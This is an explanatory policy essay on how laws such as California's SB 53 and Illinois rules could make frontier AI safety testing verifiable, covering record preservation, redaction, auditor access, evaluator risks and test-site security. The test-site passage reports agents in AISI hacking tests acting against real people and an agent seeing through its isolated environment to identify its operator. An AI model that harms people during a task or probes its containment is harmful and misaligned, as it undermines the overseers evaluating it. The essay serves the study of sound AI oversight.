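Even where AI laws do not require it, a party that expects a lawsuit in an American federal court must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If the party destroys the information to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party. But this duty begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and by then a developer may have routinely deleted the tested version. A statute could prevent this by requiring developers to keep, for the same ten years as the documents, a sealed copy of each version whose test results they rely on.

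### Trade secrets, hazardous details and the test site

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the public report. Readers would have to trust the third party, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

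Illinois allows developers to require that auditors work on the developer's premises, and to restrict note-taking and copying. This protects secrets but may leave the auditor unable to prove later what the documents contained. An auditor could ask to record a cryptographic hash of each file, which reveals nothing about the file's contents and would expose any later change. The state's Attorney General also receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, and so may need a subpoena to learn what the auditor saw.

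Giving evaluators more access creates more risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI, nevertheless advises against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests. The report, which drew on 39 experts, sets out the risks of each kind of access so that the precautions can fit them. Accounts that expire, logs of every action and staff checks hinder testing far less than refusing access.

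A model can also threaten the site where it is tested. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October. It had also tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. In an earlier experiment, an agent in an isolated environment identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history, despite precautions.

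Security restrictions can make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a model tested without it may perform worse than it would for an attacker. The evidence file should therefore record any restriction that evaluators imposed for safety, and the safety margin should account for it.

### Is "trust but verify" enough?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, defends leaving much of this work to developers. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents,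 and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also identifies choices that will shape the law in practice, such as how detailed frameworks should be.

The main objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives no state agency a right to test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the Act only in fairly egregious cases. An attorney general can tell from the outside that a document is missing, but not that a biology test gave the model too few attempts.

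Companies prefer to keep outside testing flexible. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a threshold, how people will use it and what expertise the company already has. This is partly reasonable, because a minor update does not need a month of outside testing. But the developer usually relies on its own test to measure how close the model is to the threshold, so a poor test could also give it a reason not to have that test checked.

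Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses these moves, which do not refute its argument but do show how small the pool of experts is. That will make it hard to find auditors for Illinois who know the field and have no ties to its companies.
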